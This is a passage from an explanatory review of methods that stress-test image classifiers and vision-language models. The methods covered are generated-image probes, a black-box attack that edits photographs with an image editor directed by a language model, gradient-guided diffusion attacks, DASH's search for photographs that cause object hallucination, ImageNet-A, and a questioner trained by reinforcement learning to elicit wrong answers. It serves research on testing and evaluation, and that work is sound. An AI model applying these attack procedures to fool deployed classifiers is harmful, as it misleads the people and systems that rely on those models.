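A generator can draw the wrong thing, in which case the classifier may be right to disagree with the prompt. Wiles and colleagues checked 2,000 images generated by Imagen and found that 3.95% didn't show the requested class, and 1.45% showed something from a different family of objects. Both rates are higher than the 0.48% failure rate for plain flies, so drawing errors could account for much of a failure rate that low. Longer prompts make drawing errors more likely. For example, a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side produced a lemon and no visible saltshaker.

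Wiles and colleagues used real photographs from the web to check failures found in generated pictures. The classifier mistook flies for bees in none of 30 images of flies and in two of 30 images of flies on flowers. The team then ran web searches for 36 other pairs of labels and tested five ResNet-50s on the first 100 results for each description. The rate at which jeeps were mistaken for snowplows rose from 5.84% to 21.89% when the jeep was parked in snow, compared with a rise from 0.30% to 17.86% in generated pictures. The failure therefore also occurs in real photographs, but snow made it about four times as common there and about 60 times as common in generated pictures.

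Only six of the 36 pairs produced any of the expected errors on web images. Wiles and colleagues suggest that they had too few images, which is reasonable for failures that occur 1% of the time. But a shortage of images can't explain the result for the feather boa. When the prompt described the boa as white and fluffy, the classifier mistook 41.67% of the generated pictures for Maltese dogs, but none of the web images. Either the web search returned boas that didn't fit the description, or the generated boas looked more like dogs than real ones do.

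### Combinations of attributes

PromptAttack starts from a list of attributes instead of from observed errors. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, listed viewpoints, sizes, colours, kinds of weather and backgrounds for a minivan, which gave 18,720 combinations. They tested 1,230 of these, chosen so that every trio of values from different attributes appeared at least once, and generated 16 pictures of each.

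One combination was a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer labelled 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowplows, although it consistently labelled them as minivans when only one attribute changed. Metzen and colleagues suggest that orange vehicles and snowy forests are both cues for a snowplow, while the rear view hides whether there is a blade on the front. A search that changes one attribute at a time would have missed this failure.

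Metzen and colleagues also compared networks to rule out drawing errors. VGG16, an older network, labelled 25% of the pictures from this prompt as snowplows, but ConvNeXt-B labelled only 1% that way. If the generator had drawn snowplows, ConvNeXt-B should have classified them correctly too. They then found 16 real photographs that fitted the description. ConvNeXt-B labelled six of them as snowplows, and VGG16 and ResNet-50 labelled eight each. This confirms the failure, but the generated pictures had badly understated ConvNeXt-B's weakness. The sample is also tiny and has no matching set of ordinary minivans.

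In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) search combinations of attributes within an existing set of photographs, because generated pictures may differ from real ones in ways that bias the test. They label the attributes with CLIP, then estimate its error rates and correct for them. Their search can only find failures on combinations that appear in the photographs.

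### Editing one photograph

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) searches for an instruction that makes an image editor change a particular photograph so that the classifier mislabels it. The method, Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA), allows three types of edit: a new background, different weather or atmosphere, and a change to the object's material or colour. Gemma 4 E4B, a small vision-language model, writes the instructions, and FLUX.2 [klein], the image editor, carries them out. ASA is a black-box attack because it needs only the classifier's confidence scores.

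The search maximises a margin, which is the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong label for the edited picture minus its confidence in the correct one. If the classifier gives the correct label, "school bus", 55% and its next choice, "minibus", 30%, the margin is −0.25, and the search has to raise it above zero.

The table shows a search that starts from a photograph of a school bus on a street. The instructions and scores are invented, but the steps come from the published algorithm.

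| Query | Edit | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background: a gravel car park | −0.70 |
| 2 | Weather: heavy snow at dusk | −0.35 |
| 3 | Material: faded, rusty paint | −0.60 |
| 4 | Snow at dusk and rusty paint | −0.10 |
| 5 | Snow at dusk, rusty paint and the car park | −0.20 |
| 6 | Background: a mountain pass | −0.40 |
| 7 | Weather: wet snow stuck to the sides of the bus | −0.15 |
| 8 | Material: dull, scratched metal | −0.55 |
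| 9 | Wet snow and rusty paint | +0.08 |

Gemma first proposes one edit of each type. Snow at dusk has the highest margin, so it is the winner and the other two are losers. ASA then tries to combine the edits. Starting from the winner, it adds the others one at a time, best first, and keeps each only if the margin rises. It keeps the rusty paint, which raises the margin, and drops the car park, which lowers it. The search is greedy because it never goes back to test whether the car park would have worked better without the rust.

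In the second round, Gemma receives the scores of the winning and losing edits. Its instructions are to propose a more specific version of the winner and avoid whatever the losers had in common, but it still proposes one edit of each type. None of the three new edits beats the earlier combination of snow and rust, so ASA builds on that combination. It tries wet snow first because that scored best of the three. A combination can contain only one edit of each type, so wet snow replaces snow at dusk, and the margin becomes positive.

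Gemma now compares the edited bus image with the original, side by side, and checks whether the result is plausible, whether the main object still fits its description, and whether anything changed that shouldn't have. If Gemma approves the edit, the search ends after nine queries. Otherwise, its criticism goes into the record for the next round. The search stops after 100 queries if it hasn't succeeded.

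### Success within 100 queries

Song and colleagues compared ASA with four older query attacks, AdvFlow, DIFAttack, CGAttack and MCGAttack, on an ImageNet-compatible set of 1,000 photographs. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average number of queries in successful attacks.

| Classifier | ASA | MCGAttack | DIFAttack | CGAttack | AdvFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.10%, 9.10 | 82.62%, 4.16 | 46.67%, 36.99 | 43.99%, 18.11 | 18.56%, 18.28 |
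| ConvNeXt | 87.22%, 13.76 | 49.39%, 29.96 | 17.18%, 46.43 | 22.19%, 16.08 | 5.83%, 32.30 |
| Swin | 89.34%, 12.76 | 23.82%, 30.78 | 23.93%, 45.81 | 19.54%, 26.06 | 4.08%, 24.00 |
| DeiT | 88.03%, 11.73 | 26.59%, 35.20 | 25.42%, 48.42 | 16.31%, 35.32 | 5.93%, 27.54 |
| Vision Mamba | 90.90%, 11.23 | 32.12%, 29.48 | 26.45%, 43.44 | 17.67%, 19.13 | 8.14%, 29.93 |
| MambaVision | 77.90%, 14.48 | 20.85%, 34.67 | 17.22%, 51.99 | 13.38%, 25.90 | 3.42%, 29.33 |

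ASA had the highest success rate on every classifier. MCGAttack needed fewer queries on ResNet-50, but it first required more than 19 hours of training, which ASA doesn't need. ASA took an average of 26 seconds per picture. Its query counts exclude all runs of Gemma and FLUX. This matters little to an attacker who pays per query or wants to avoid notice, but it matters to a developer who pays for the whole test.

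The 100-query limit puts the older attacks at a disadvantage, because query attacks usually have a budget of 10,000 to 100,000, according to *STBA* (2024). Most of the older methods also have to keep their pixel changes small, whereas ASA can replace the background and repaint the object. The table therefore compares optimisers and search spaces at once. It shows that a few large, well-chosen edits fool these classifiers in far fewer queries than small pixel changes do, but not that a language model is a better optimiser.

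### What a neutral edit would show

FLUX redraws the whole photograph, even if the instruction mentions only the weather. Some of the errors could therefore come from the redrawing rather than from the snow or rust. The natural control is to apply a neutral edit, such as an instruction to reproduce the photograph unchanged, and count the new errors. The main results of Song and colleagues include no such control.

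Evidence from other generators is mixed. *PRISM* (2025) reports that a classifier's scores hardly changed when a diffusion model reconstructed medical images without editing them. But *Stable Attribute Group Editing for Reliable Few-shot Image Generation* (2023) found that an older type of generator lost local details that classifiers need, even though the reconstructions looked similar to the originals to the human eye. Neither result shows how FLUX affects ImageNet classifiers. A control would also have to account for repeated attempts, because ASA can submit up to 100 redrawn versions of a photograph and succeeds if the classifier gets any one of them wrong.

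Ordinary errors on the unedited photographs can explain little of the 94.10%, because a ResNet-50 misclassified 5.3% of what appears to be the same set (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025, *NatADiff*).

Most of the edits did not destroy the object either. Of all the pictures that ASA made to attack Swin, 89.3% fooled it, but MambaVision mislabelled only 36.7%. MambaVision must therefore have correctly labelled at least about 59% of the pictures that fooled Swin, even if it was right about all the others. Enough of the object remained in those pictures for another classifier to name it, though the editor may still have left traces that confuse Swin and not MambaVision.

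### One model proposes and approves

Gemma both writes the edit instruction and checks the resulting image. If it treats a school bus repainted white as still a school bus, it may suggest that edit and then approve the result, although many people would call it a minibus. The check still helps catch FLUX's mistakes, such as a missing wheel, because Gemma didn't generate the image, but it is much weaker against Gemma's own errors about how an edit affects the label.

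In the check, Gemma is also given the name of the intended object. It is easier to agree that a snow-covered shape is consistent with a bus than to name the shape without help, as the classifier must. A fairer test would show people, or at least a different model, only the edited picture and ask what it contains.

Repeated attempts make this worse. The published pseudocode chooses which combination to build on by margin alone, so the search can build on one that Gemma has rejected and keep submitting variations of a bad picture until Gemma accepts one. Some accepted pictures may therefore reflect mistakes by Gemma as well as by the classifier.

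Song and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the instruction mentioned another ImageNet class, such as "snowplow", and the classifier gave that label. Between 0.9% and 6.5% of the instructions mentioned another class.

### Reusing an instruction on new photographs

An instruction that works on one photograph may work only because of something peculiar to that photograph. To test for this, Song and colleagues applied the successful instructions unchanged to 21,500 new photographs from the same 430 classes and tested 11 classifiers on the results. They compared full ASA with two reduced versions. One omitted the three edit types, the feedback and the combining step, and the other omitted only the combining step.

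| Classifier used in the search | Unstructured, average error | Without combining, average error | Full ASA, average error | Full ASA, error of the searched classifier | Full ASA, error of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 31.12% | 35.27% | 43.44% | 36.68% | 49.45% |
| ConvNeXt | 31.34% | 37.36% | 43.84% | 34.64% | 50.06% |
| Vision Mamba | 26.70% | 35.46% | 41.79% | 39.41% | 47.32% |

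These figures include photographs that the classifier would have got wrong without any edit. The ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues trained had a 24% error rate on ImageNet. If the ResNet-50 here has a similar error rate on unedited photographs, the instructions found on ConvNeXt would have added about 26 percentage points to reach 50.06%, and the unstructured instructions about 10 points to reach 33.79%. Subtracting ordinary errors therefore makes the effect smaller but the full method's relative advantage larger.

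Part of that advantage may come from how Song and colleagues scored the methods. When a method found no working instruction for a class, they counted all 50 photographs of that class as successes for the classifier. A method that found instructions for more classes would therefore score higher even if each instruction were no more reusable.

The last two columns also suggest that the instructions don't exploit a weakness specific to one classifier. Instructions found by attacking ConvNeXt, Swin or Vision Mamba caused more errors on ResNet-50 than on the classifier attacked. If each search had found such a weakness in its target, we would expect more errors on the target. More likely, snow, clutter and odd materials make objects harder to recognise in general, and older networks such as ResNet-50 handle these conditions less well than newer ones. Song and colleagues describe the instructions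 as reusable vulnerabilities, which fits the results if the term means conditions that are hard for many classifiers.

### Guiding the generator with gradients

ASA uses its editor only to turn words into pictures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, distinguish attacks of this kind from those that exploit a diffusion model's gradients. *SD-NAE*, a gradient-based attack, takes a prompt such as "a high-quality image of cat" and adjusts the list of numbers that represents the word "cat", following the classifier's gradient back through the generator. A ResNet-50 correctly labelled all 200 starting pictures, so the search produced every failure. Twenty gradient steps produced a failure for 43.5% of the pictures. Adjusting the encoding of the whole prompt worked for 20%, and adjusting the generator's starting noise worked for 10%, so the search space made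 a large difference even though all three searches used gradients. Some of the resulting pictures looked absurd.

NatADiff, a method by Collins and colleagues, uses gradients while the picture is being generated. Each step steers the picture towards a prompt that names both the true class and a wrong one, and for most of the process the classifier's gradient also pushes it towards the wrong label. The method averages the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the picture, which weakens the crafted noise that gradients tend to produce. Collins and colleagues found that an earlier guidance method without such measures produced pictures that differed from unguided ones by little more than a norm-bounded perturbation.

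With gradients from a ResNet-50, NatADiff fooled that network 99.3% of the time and eight other classifiers between 45.3% and 72.1% of the time. PGD did equally well on the ResNet-50 but hardly raised the others' error rates above those for unedited photographs. However, unedited photographs are the wrong baseline for pictures that a generator made from scratch. The earlier guidance method also fooled the other classifiers 26% to 35% of the time, even though its changes resembled the small perturbations that barely transfer. This suggests that the classifiers get roughly 30% of the generator's pictures wrong without any attack. *SD-NAE* provides further evidence, since its ResNet-50 reached 90% accuracy on generated pictures for only 25 of 100 ImageNet classes before any optimisation.

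Visible artefacts can inflate the results further. *VENOM* (2025) describes a trade-off between success rate and image quality in earlier diffusion attacks. NatADiff had its highest average success rate, 73.2%, when it aimed for randomly chosen wrong labels using gradients from a large vision transformer, but those images also had the worst quality scores in the comparison. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the artefacts artificially raised the success rate.

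## Finding real photographs that cause hallucinations

Artefacts in generated pictures matter less if a search uses the pictures only to look up real photographs. DASH (Augustin et al.) does this to find photographs in which a VLM reports an object that isn't there, an error called object hallucination. For example, it looks for photographs that contain no leopard but make the VLM answer "Yes" to "Can you see a leopard in this image?" Unlike SNAFUE, it returns whole, unedited photographs.

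### A loss with two terms

DASH starts with a generated picture $x$ and changes it to make "Yes" more likely. On its own, this objective has an easy and useless solution, which is to draw a leopard. DASH therefore adds an object detector, a separate model that estimates whether a leopard is present, and minimises

$$-\log p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{Yes}\mid x)\;-\;\log\big(1-p_{\text{det}}(\text{leopard}\mid x)\big).$$

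The first term falls as the VLM becomes more confident in "Yes", and the second rises as the detector becomes more confident that the image contains a leopard. Suppose a picture of an actual leopard gets 99% from the VLM and 95% from the detector. Its loss is 0.01 + 3.00, or 3.01. A picture of a spotted cushion that gets 80% from the VLM and 5% from the detector has a loss of 0.22 + 0.05, or 0.27, so the search would select the cushion over the leopard.

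### Why the pictures stay meaningful

To avoid the noise that pixel optimisation tends to produce, DASH changes the text conditioning of SDXL, a diffusion model. The conditioning is the list of vectors that SDXL computes from a written prompt and uses to guide the picture. *DiG-IN* (2023), an earlier method on which DASH builds, relies on the fact that a diffusion model without random steps always produces the same picture from the same starting noise $z$ and conditioning $C$. The picture is then a function $x=G(z,C)$, and the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss $L$:

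$$\nabla_C L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_x L,\qquad J=\frac{\partial G}{\partial C}.$$

The factor $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, which a pixel attack would follow directly. The matrix $J$ describes how each pixel changes when the conditioning changes slightly. If no small change in the conditioning can produce a particular noise pattern, multiplying by $J^{\top}$ removes that pattern from the gradient. Only changes that the generator can produce remain, such as a different material or rounder spots.

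The difference comes from SDXL's training, which taught it to turn conditioning into plausible pictures. The number of dimensions doesn't explain it, because SDXL represents a prompt with 77 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, or 157,696 numbers, slightly more than a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains. The optimiser can also reach conditioning that no sentence would produce, which allows finer adjustments than rewording a prompt. *DiG-IN* cites the imprecision of text as a reason for guiding the generator directly.

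DASH uses each generated picture as a search query and then discards it because the picture, like SNAFUE's synthetic patches, may still contain subtle crafted patterns.

### From 50 prompts to a cluster of beads

For "leopard", the search works like this:

1. Have a language model write 50 prompts for scenes that contain no leopard but might make a VLM report one.
2. Generate a picture from each prompt, then adjust its conditioning along the gradient to lower the loss.
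3. For each optimised picture, retrieve the most similar photographs from ReLAION-5B, a collection of links to billions of captioned pictures on the web. Similarity here means closeness between the representations that CLIP computes.
4. Put the question to the VLM for every retrieved photograph, and run the detector on it. Keep the photograph only if the VLM answers "Yes" and the detector finds no leopard.
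5. Use each remaining photograph as a new query, retrieve its neighbours, and filter them in the same way.
6. Group the photographs that are left into clusters of similar ones.

One of the pictures optimised for "leopard" came to show beads, and the retrieval found real photographs of beads in which the VLM also reported a leopard. Small, closely packed round shapes may resemble a leopard's coat, but the search doesn't test that explanation.

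The second retrieval (line 5) makes the method productive. The first retrieval finds a few photographs that fool the VLM, and the second uses those photographs as queries, instead of generated images, to look for more in the same region.

Augustin and colleagues applied DASH to three open VLMs (Google's PaliGemma-3B and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT) for 380 kinds of object. They found more than 19,000 clusters in total, containing about 950,000 images.

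A version called DASH-LLM tests how much the gradients contribute by skipping the optimisation and using the language model's prompts themselves as queries. For PaliGemma, it found 99,300 images, compared with 221,700 for the version with optimised pictures. A language model can suggest scenes where people would expect a leopard, or things that obviously resemble one, but it has no feedback from the VLM, so it's unlikely to suggest beads.

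The optimised version also takes much more computation. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that takes about ten seconds per picture on one A100, a data-centre chip, and is about five times as fast as DASH. That puts DASH at about 50 seconds per picture, so optimising 50 pictures for each of 380 objects would take one chip about 11 days per VLM. A language model could write many more prompts in that time. With equal computation, the advantage might therefore be smaller than 2.2 to 1, although extra prompts would probably bring diminishing returns.

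### What a cluster establishes

A single photograph may cause a VLM to hallucinate because of an accident of lighting or composition. Fifty similar photographs that all cause hallucinations are better evidence of a systematic error caused by a feature they share. A developer can also look at the cluster and guess what that feature is.

But DASH keeps only the failures. A cluster of 50 photographs of beads would look the same whether DASH had retrieved 60 photographs or 5,000. With 60, the VLM would have a serious problem with beads, while with 5,000 it would be right at least 99% of the time, assuming that none of the photographs showed a leopard. The size of a cluster is therefore little guide to how often the error occurs. It would be more informative for the pipeline to report the share of retrieved photographs that passed the filter. Better still, a tester could collect new photographs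 of beads without using the VLM and count the errors, much as Johnson and colleagues checked people's descriptions of an object detector's weak spots.

DASH also always asks the same question and requires a one-word answer, and some VLMs tend to answer "Yes" when forced to choose. A model that wrongly reports a leopard might still describe the photograph correctly if asked what it shows.

### Other models and the DASH-B benchmark

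DASH needs gradients, so it can only search open models. Augustin and colleagues tested the resulting photographs on seven other VLMs to see whether the errors transfer. They also used some of the photographs to build DASH-B, a benchmark that anyone can run on a new model without repeating the search. They describe it as 2,682 images covering 70 kinds of object. Half of the images come from the DASH pipeline and don't contain the object in question, and the other half contain it, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

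The table shows six of the 18 models on their leaderboard.

| Model | Right when the object is absent | Right when the object is present | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 95.7% | 86.3% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 57.3% | 97.8% | 77.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 60.2% | 90.1% | 75.1% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 50.3% | 97.8% | 74.1% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 26.4% | 97.7% | 62.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna | 10.4% | 96.9% | 53.7% |

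Errors found on open models carry over to others. GPT-4o-mini, which DASH had not searched, wrongly reported that the object was present in 23% of the object-free photographs, and the InternVL models did so in 43% to 50%. PaliGemma-3B and the LLaVA-1.6 (LLaVA-NeXT) family did worse, but the comparison is unfair because DASH had searched PaliGemma and two of the LLaVA models and selected photographs that fooled them.

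Accuracy on DASH-B also depends on a model's tendency to answer "Yes". LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, scored slightly higher than InternVL2.5-78B, with 78 billion. The smaller model missed about 10% of the objects that were present, compared with 2% for the larger one, so its score may be partly due to a general tendency to answer "No".

*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results on the benchmark, which it calls simply DASH. It compares DASH with POPE and RePOPE. POPE is an older set of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs from COCO, a widely used labelled collection, and RePOPE is a version of POPE with corrected labels.

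| Model | POPE | RePOPE | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniLMM-12B | 88.0% | 93.8% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 92.4% | 74.6% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 88.6% | 91.5% | 68.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 88.2% | 92.3% | 58.0% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 89.5% | 91.8% | 55.8% |

The five models score within 2.3 percentage points of one another on RePOPE, which uses ordinary photographs from COCO. Their scores span 23 points on DASH-B, which uses photographs selected for causing errors, and the model with the best POPE score comes last.

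InternVL-3.5-14B also scored 55.8%, far below the older InternVL2.5-8B, which has 71.7% on the leaderboard. If it recognised about 97% of the objects that were present, as its predecessors did, it must have wrongly reported an object in about 85% of the photographs that lacked it. Newer models in this family are therefore not reliably better at this task, although differences in the test set-up may account for some of the gap. Neither list includes the leading commercial models of 2026.

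### When the detector is wrong

DASH's results depend on the detector's accuracy. If the detector misses a leopard half hidden in a tree and the VLM correctly answers "Yes", DASH wrongly records a hallucination. In a human check of DASH's results, 5.2% of the images contained the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous. If the checked images are representative, about 49,000 of the 950,000 images are detector errors and 74,000 are ambiguous. The remaining 87%, about 827,000 images, would be real VLM errors.

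Even with a good detector, a large share of the results can be false, because the filter keeps photographs in which the detector missed the object. Suppose that DASH retrieves 1,000 photographs, of which 200 show a leopard. The detector misses 2% of the leopards, so four of these photographs pass the filter. The VLM wrongly answers "Yes" for 5% of the 800 photographs without a leopard, which adds 40 real hallucinations. Four of the 44 results, or 9%, are then false. With a better VLM that hallucinates on only 0.5% of the 800, there would be only four real hallucinations and half of the results would be false, so a human check becomes more important as VLMs improve.

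POPE shows how much label errors can matter, though its labels come from COCO's annotators and not from a detector. Neuhaus and Hein, two of DASH's creators, relabelled POPE's images in *RePOPE* (2025) and found that the corrections noticeably changed the ranking of models. *SpecLook* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding where a VLM should look in a picture, reports 234 answers that POPE counted as wrong. Of these, 137 were right according to RePOPE's labels, 41 were answers to questions that RePOPE had removed as ambiguous, and only 56, about a quarter, were still wrong.

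DASH can also discard a real hallucination if the detector mistakenly detects a leopard in a photograph of beads. The human check can't measure how often this happens, because it covers only the photographs that DASH kept. The loss makes DASH miss more of these cases by steering the search away from images that fool both models. Even so, a separate detector is a stronger safeguard than the check in Song and colleagues' search, where the model that proposed an edit also approved the result.

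### What the photograph library leaves out

DASH can only return photographs from its library. If an optimised picture shows an unusual scene that fools the VLM, the nearest photographs may lack the feature that caused the error. The VLM then answers correctly on those photographs, the filter removes them, and DASH doesn't report the weakness. A cluster is evidence of a problem, but the lack of one may only mean that few photographs of such scenes are online.

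Yazdan Parast and colleagues reran DASH on about 118,000 photographs from COCO because the search service for ReLAION-5B is private, and their results showed how much the library matters. For ten kinds of object, the optimised version found 42 photographs that fooled Qwen2.5-VL, and DASH-LLM found 57. On LLaVA-1.6, DASH-LLM found 153, but the optimised version needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on their chips because it has to hold the VLM, the generator and the detector at once.

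The advantage of optimisation therefore disappeared on the small library. An optimised picture is a very specific query, which is of little use if nothing in the library resembles it. The numbers are too small to show that DASH-LLM is better there, and 42 of its 57 photographs were for "bottle". Neither version found any photographs for "traffic light" or "toilet". The library may not account for the whole drop, because Qwen2.5-VL is a different model from those in the original experiments.

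GHOST, proposed by Yazdan Parast and colleagues, doesn't need the library because it keeps the pictures it generates. It starts from a photograph without the object and adjusts the photograph's CLIP representation until the VLM is likely to answer "Yes", with a penalty for moving towards CLIP's representation of the object's name. A diffusion model then redraws the photograph from the adjusted representation, and a detector screens the result. In one case, the stem of a banana came to resemble the edge of a knife, and several VLMs reported a knife.

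GHOST's search succeeded for 29.9% of 9,423 starting photographs on Qwen2.5-VL. Yazdan Parast and colleagues contrast this attack success rate with 0.1% for DASH on COCO, but the two figures measure different things. DASH's figure is the number of failures it found divided by the number of photographs in COCO, and it depends mostly on how many photographs that cause hallucinations COCO happens to contain. Yazdan Parast and colleagues acknowledge that DASH aims to uncover naturally occurring failures in very large collections, not to produce as many as possible.

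The pictures that GHOST made to fool Qwen2.5-VL caused the same hallucination in GPT-4o 66.5% of the time and in Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.6% of the time. People who looked at these pictures said that the object was present in 13.7% of their answers, so the labels are about as valid as DASH's. But a generated picture, such as a banana redrawn with a knife-like stem, shows only that a picture of this kind would fool the model. DASH finds real photographs that are already on the web, so a user could upload one.

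## Unaltered photographs: selected images and hard questions

DASH needs gradients and an image generator to find real photographs that fool a model. A simpler method is to download many labelled photographs, run a model on all of them, and keep the ones it gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Natural Adversarial Examples* to build ImageNet-A, a widely used set of 7,500 photographs.

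### Building ImageNet-A

They started with 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is serious, but mistaking one breed of terrier for a very similar one isn't. For each class, they did the following:

1. Download photographs that users of sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist have tagged with the class.
2. Run two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph. Discard the photograph if either network gets any crop right or gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
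3. Keep at most 15 photographs for each confusion, such as Persian cats labelled as lynxes, so that a few common mistakes don't fill the set.
4. Pick out by hand the clear photographs that show only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, the search began with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and graduate students picked 80 of those. This method searches for failures by trying every photograph, without an optimiser.

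Ordinary classifiers were usually at least 90% accurate on normal ImageNet photographs of these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, and DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2%. The best model in the original paper, a vision transformer, scored 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% right.

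Many of the errors seemed to come from backgrounds. The networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, and feeders with hummingbirds. Their predictions were also unstable. A classifier labeled different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

### What the filter does to a comparison

ResNet-50's score of 2.17% is a poor measure of how often it fails on ordinary photographs, because the filter discarded 89% of the dragonfly pictures before scoring. Filtering also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each misclassify 100 of 1,000 photographs, and 60 of these errors are on the same photographs. Keeping only A's errors leaves 100 photographs, on which A scores 0% and B scores 40%. Keeping only B's errors reverses the ranking, although the two models are equally accurate on the original 1,000.

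On a set filtered against A, the expected score of B is

$$P(B \text{ is right} \mid A \text{ is wrong}),$$

which depends heavily on how much the two models' errors overlap. The low score of DenseNet-121 is therefore more informative than that of ResNet-50. Nothing in the procedure forced DenseNet-121 to fail, so its 2% shows that the two networks had nearly the same weaknesses on these photographs. The 15% rule probably increased the overlap by removing near misses, which a second network might have got right.

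The vision transformer's lead of 26 percentage points over ResNet-50 is harder to interpret because it reflects both a better network and a filter that guaranteed ResNet-50 a score near zero. DASH-B has the same problem with PaliGemma, one of the models that DASH searched. A comparison is fairer if neither model is closely related to the one used for filtering.

### Current scores on ImageNet-A

The best image encoders now score about as high as people would, by Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports the results below. The encoders matched each picture to written class names, without training on ImageNet's labels.

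| Encoder | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B | 0.1 billion | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 55.0% |
| Perception Encoder B | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| SigLIP2-L | 0.3 billion | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP2-g | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 92.6% |

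The large encoders score higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet because ImageNet-A has fewer classes and leaves out the ones that are easy to confuse. Comparing the encoders with each other is more informative. SigLIP2-B beats SigLIP-B by only two points on ImageNet but by ten on ImageNet-A. The larger encoders also used higher-resolution images, so size may not explain their whole advantage.

Captions aren't essential for a high score. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an encoder that learned from pictures alone. With a simple classifier trained on ImageNet added, the encoder scored 86.9%, compared with 89.0% for the largest Perception Encoder tested the same way.

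These encoders were trained on very large image collections, and ImageNet-A has been public since 2019, so their training data may include some of its photographs. Any such overlap would inflate their scores.

Smaller and older encoders still perform poorly. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on ImageNet-A, on photographs of objects with misleading text attached, such as a handwritten label naming something else, and on pictures of animals made by an image generator. An evolutionary search had refined the generator's prompts until the pictures caused errors. One prompt described two green dogs in clothes, stretching on a foggy day.

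SigLIP2 did best on nearly all the tests. CLIP scored 38.25% on the generated animals, which belonged to only ten classes. Versions of CLIP trained to resist pixel attacks scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the photographs with misleading text, both lower than ordinary CLIP's scores.

Selection may also have affected the results on generated animals. Jia and colleagues don't name the classifier that their prompt search was trying to fool. If it was a version of CLIP, the pictures would exaggerate CLIP's weakness compared with SigLIP2's. A comparison between model families also depends partly on which model sizes the tester picks, since SigLIP2's scores on ImageNet-A in the table above range from 55.0% to 90.5%. The audit concentrated on image encoders with separate components added for each task, so its results may not apply to complete assistants.

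### A model trained to ask hard questions

A VLM that recognises everything in a photograph can still give a wrong answer when someone asks about a detail. A tester can therefore leave the photographs alone and search over questions. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, used reinforcement learning to train one VLM, the questioner, to ask questions that another VLM, the answerer, gets wrong. They used 1,000 photographs chosen at random from COCO. Training repeats these steps:

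1. Show the questioner a photograph and have it write two questions, one after the other.
2. Give the photograph and the questions to the answerer.
3. Have a third VLM, the verifier, check whether each question is valid and each answer is right.
4. Compute a reward for each question.
5. Adjust the questioner's weights to make outputs with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward for a question is

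$$R=\lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{meaning}}+\delta_{\text{opening}})\,V\,(1-C)\;-\;\lambda_2\,(1-V).$$

- $V$ is 1 if the question is valid and 0 otherwise. A valid question is grammatical, stands on its own, requires looking at the picture, and has one clear answer.
- $C$ is 1 if the answerer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so only wrong answers earn a positive reward.
- $\delta_{\text{meaning}}$ rewards new subjects. It is 1 minus the similarity between the question and the closest earlier question about the same photograph that the answerer got wrong.
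- $\delta_{\text{opening}}$ rewards new types of question. It is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of earlier questions, across all photographs, that began with the same two words.
- The last term is a penalty for invalid questions. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative weight of the two parts.

Suppose both constants are 1, and the questioner asks a valid "How many" question that the answerer gets wrong. If the closest earlier question has a similarity of 0.6, and nine earlier questions began with "How many", the questioner's reward is 0.4 + 0.1, or 0.5. The reward would be 0 if the answerer were right, and −1 if the question were invalid. Repeating the question would earn very little, because its similarity to the earlier one would be 1.

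The search is a black-box method because it needs only the answerer's replies. Training uses a gradient with respect to the questioner's weights, not the tested model's.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, as both questioner and answerer, and the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking as verifier. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, judged the final questions and answers.

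| Questioner | Valid questions | Wrong answers to valid questions | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.73% | 32.20% | 109 |
| Prompted to follow up on the answerer's replies | 76.63% | 39.89% | 107 |
| Fine-tuned on its own successful questions | 88.37% | 38.36% | 103 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.44% | 47.58% | 126 |
| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on published hard questions | 86.70% | 50.73% | 109 |
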